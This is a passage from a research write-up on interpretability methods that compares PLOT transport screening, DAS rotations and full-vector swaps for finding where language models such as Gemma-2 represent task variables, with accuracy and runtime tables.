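The middle layer is clearly the best match for the answer position, but standard transport sends more of the position's mass to early layer A. One of the two variables has to supply layer A, and the transport cost is 1.2 lower for the position than for the token. At the middle layer, it is only 0.8 lower. With two variables, standard transport ranks layers only by this difference, so a layer that matches neither variable well can rank first. Unbalanced transport largely avoids this problem by leaving the early layers almost empty.

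Something similar probably happened in Gemma-2. Standard transport chose layer 6 for the answer position in all five repeats, and full-vector swaps there had 0% accuracy. Since PLOT keeps the best of six layers, the other five must have scored 0% too. The last token is the same in every prompt, so in the early layers its vector probably contains little about the question, and swapping it leaves the answer unchanged.

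Unbalanced transport selected layer 17 in three repeats, with about 77% accuracy, and layer 19 in the other two, with about 69%. For the answer token, both versions always selected layer 24, with at least 96.5% accuracy.

An analyst could mistake a score of 0% for evidence that Gemma-2 does not compute the answer position. A full-vector swap at layer 17 would have shown that it does.

### Time saved and accuracy lost

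With unbalanced transport, PLOT reduced the search on Gemma-2 from 520 rotations to 20. The table gives averages over the five repeats.

| | Full DAS search | PLOT, then DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 520 | 20 |
| Runtime | 510 minutes | 25 minutes |
| IIA, answer position | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| IIA, answer token | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Mean IIA | 89.6% | 87.5% |

The search was 20 times as fast. The 20 rotations took 59 seconds each, or about 20 of the 25 minutes, and the swaps and the matching took about five minutes.

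The score at the answer position fell by 4.1 points, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so the drop could be due to chance. But some loss is likely, because the full search can choose from every layer. Layer 19 may also be a worse place to train DAS than layer 17. Scores for the individual repeats would help settle this.

On the binary adder, the full search trained 60 rotations, one for each combination of three carries, four steps and five subspace sizes. PLOT reduced this to 15 by picking one step for each carry. Runtime fell from 54.7 to 15.2 seconds, and IIA stayed at 99.1%. This is an easier test because the search has only four steps to choose from, and the way the network reads its input already suggests where each carry should be.

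PLOT can also skip DAS and swap the neurons or principal components that match best. On the equality task, it matched the two variables directly to 48 neurons and reached 99.3% accuracy in 4 seconds, while a DAS search took 184 seconds to reach 99.7%. On Gemma-2, the most accurate version without DAS took 62 minutes and averaged 86.6%, so it was slower than training DAS at one layer and no more accurate.

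### Counting successful swaps instead

A simpler screen would skip the transport step and rank the layers by the accuracy of full-vector swaps, all of which PLOT already runs. With 200 pairs and 26 layers, these swaps take 5,200 altered runs of the network. Training a single rotation takes up to 20,000 runs, because DAS passes over the 200 pairs up to 100 times, and each run also needs backpropagation. Screening all 26 layers at each of 40 tokens would take 208,000 runs, about as many as training ten rotations. The time saved therefore comes from testing full vectors before training, whether or not the screen uses transport.

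Transport uses more information than accuracy because it depends on how the scores of all 26 letters change, while accuracy depends only on the top answer. A swap that makes the right letter more likely without ranking it first counts as a failure when measuring accuracy, but it can still improve the match.

Chang and colleagues compared several ways of matching, using a version of PLOT that picks groups of neurons within the chosen layer and does not train DAS. "Which letters" means matching by the changes in the letters' scores, as described above. "Size only" means matching only by how much the output changed on each pair and whether the answer should have changed.

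| Matching method | Mean IIA | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced transport, which letters | 83.3% | 49 minutes |
| Unbalanced transport, size only | 86.2% | 41 minutes |
| Cosine similarity, which letters | 80.0% | 16 minutes |
| Cosine similarity, size only | 83.1% | 17 minutes |
| Accuracy of the swaps | 85.3% | 24 minutes |

Ranking by accuracy did slightly better than the default form of transport and took half as long. The two-point difference is small compared with the variation between repeats, so the results show no clear benefit from transport. But each method chose both the layer and the neurons within it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of layer. A direct test would train DAS at the layers each method chose.

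The layers chosen in the first repeat suggest that the screens differ. For the answer position, default PLOT chose layer 17 and ranking by accuracy chose layer 18. Both methods choose the layer with the best full-vector score from their shortlist, so layer 18 was probably missing from PLOT's shortlist. The full DAS search also chose layer 17, which suggests that the best layer for a full-vector swap is not always the best for DAS.

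### Layers that a full-vector screen would reject

Muratore and Mathis call the full-vector swap "a rather crude baseline" because one vector encodes many variables. In the banana example, suppose the source changes both the letters and their order. The causal model predicts B after a swap of the answer position. But if a late layer encodes both the position and the chosen letter, the full-vector swap also copies the letter, and the network answers T. Swapping a small subspace might transfer only the position.

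Chang and colleagues' screening pairs for the answer position all require a new answer, and about half of them should also have new letters. A layer where the swap copies the source's answer would score about 50%, because copying is correct when the letters stay the same, while a layer with no influence would score 0%. Only a score of 0% is a good reason to drop a layer, but PLOT's final step keeps only the highest-scoring layer.

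Mueller and colleagues found that DAS works better than a full-vector swap at many layers. On the same kind of question in Gemma-2, IIA at the answer position averaged 77% across layers with DAS and 44% with full-vector swaps. When the attribute was a city's country, full-vector swaps did poorly at the last token in the later layers because they also replace the continent and language, but DAS scored highly at layers 18 and 19.

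However, rejecting a layer is not always a loss. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with full-vector swaps at 18,221 sites, using 78 tasks and six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Although DAS swapped only one direction, it moved the output significantly further than the full-vector swap did at 90% of the sites. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, swapping the full vector of a verb at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole input, while swapping the DAS direction had 86%.

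A part can have more effect than the whole if the rest of the vector pushes the other way. Let g be the slope of the output with respect to the vector, and Δ the source vector minus the base vector. For small changes,

g·Δ = g·QQᵀΔ + g·(Δ − QQᵀΔ).

The left side is the effect of the full-vector swap, and the right side is the effect of the DAS subspace plus the effect of the rest of the vector. If the effects in the review example added up, the rest of the vector would have an effect of −77%.

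Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full-vector swap, it mostly did. They also found 4,300 sites where DAS changed the output but the full-vector swap had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. If they are right, a screen that drops these sites avoids false positives.

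Their conclusion may not apply to Mueller and colleagues' tasks. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's pairs, the expected answer is always the one the source input would give, so a full-vector swap should succeed wherever the network uses the information. But for the answer position, the expected answer is often one that neither input would give, and a full-vector swap can fail even at a layer where the network uses that position.

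A sensible screen would therefore use pairs where copying the source's answer is correct, such as questions with reordered colours and unchanged letters. This would also let through layers that hold only the answer token, but training and testing DAS on all three kinds of source could rule those out later.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also suggest a way to handle variables stored in more than one place. They measure how much a site adds to the effect when they swap it together with another part of the sentence at the same layer. The check takes at most five altered runs per pair and no training. In their experiments the second swap rarely mattered, and where they used one, it typically added 0.2% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

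### Using DAS or masking as the screen

Sweeping the layers with DAS at a single subspace size would avoid the weakness of full-vector swaps. For two variables and 26 layers, this takes 52 rotations. Trying the other nine sizes at the best layer for each variable adds 18, for a total of 70 rotations, or 69 minutes at 59 seconds each. That is nearly three times as long as PLOT with DAS but less than a seventh as long as the full search. The early DAS experiments support choosing the layer first, since the layer mattered much more than the subspace size.

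An analyst could also choose the layer by masking. Chang and colleagues' masking search over principal components took only 15 minutes, and it can find a layer where part of the vector works better than the whole. For the answer position, it chose layer 17, as the full DAS search did in the first repeat. The analyst could then train DAS at that layer for another ten minutes. Nobody seems to have tested either of these two-step searches.

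Searching several layers at once has improved scores without reducing the computation required. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) studied how the language model Qwen3-8B classifies things, such as Amsterdam as a city. They ran DAS at each of the 36 layers, then jointly trained separate subspaces in neighbouring layers. As in RAVEL, the score averages how often the class changes as intended and how often other facts stay the same.

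The best single layer scored 58.4% with 1,024 dimensions, while four neighbouring layers with 256 dimensions each scored 66.0%. The gain came entirely from preserving other facts better, since the four-layer version changed the class slightly less often.

Searching these groups of layers first, and then searching within the best group, would not necessarily find the best single layer. With the 36 layers divided into nine groups of four, the best group covered layers 24 to 27, but the best single layer was 17.

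Other recent methods automate choices other than the layer. HyperDAS selects the token, but Sun and colleagues still had to train it at 16 layers. Muratore and Mathis's method takes its training targets from the network itself, so the analyst doesn't need to write an executable causal model but still has to sweep the layers.

Searching a single site takes the least time, but a failure there is hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model, comparing three random starts at one selected layer and position. On new problems, swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Scores on the tuning problems were similarly low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so poor generalization alone does not explain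 the failure. The carry could still be represented at another site, or these models may not use one.

### Models with more than 8 billion parameters

A screen saves more as the number of layers grows, but there is little evidence from large models. The largest model on which Chang and colleagues tested PLOT was Gemma-2 2B. They write that larger models will require more engineering, including better batching and ways to store activations.

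A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma-2 2B. If the time per rotation grows in proportion, each rotation would take roughly 26 minutes on comparable hardware. A full search for two variables would need 1,600 rotations and take about 29 days, while 20 rotations would take about nine hours, plus the time for the screen.

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, but for the largest they tested only the last layer's output at the last token, which involves no search over layers. They compared sites inside four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but only on three grammar tasks.

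In their study of pronouns, Trinley and colleagues ran a DAS sweep across layers in models of up to 13 billion parameters and used a full-vector screen in the larger ones. Running the same screen on the smaller models would show how often it picks the same layer as DAS.
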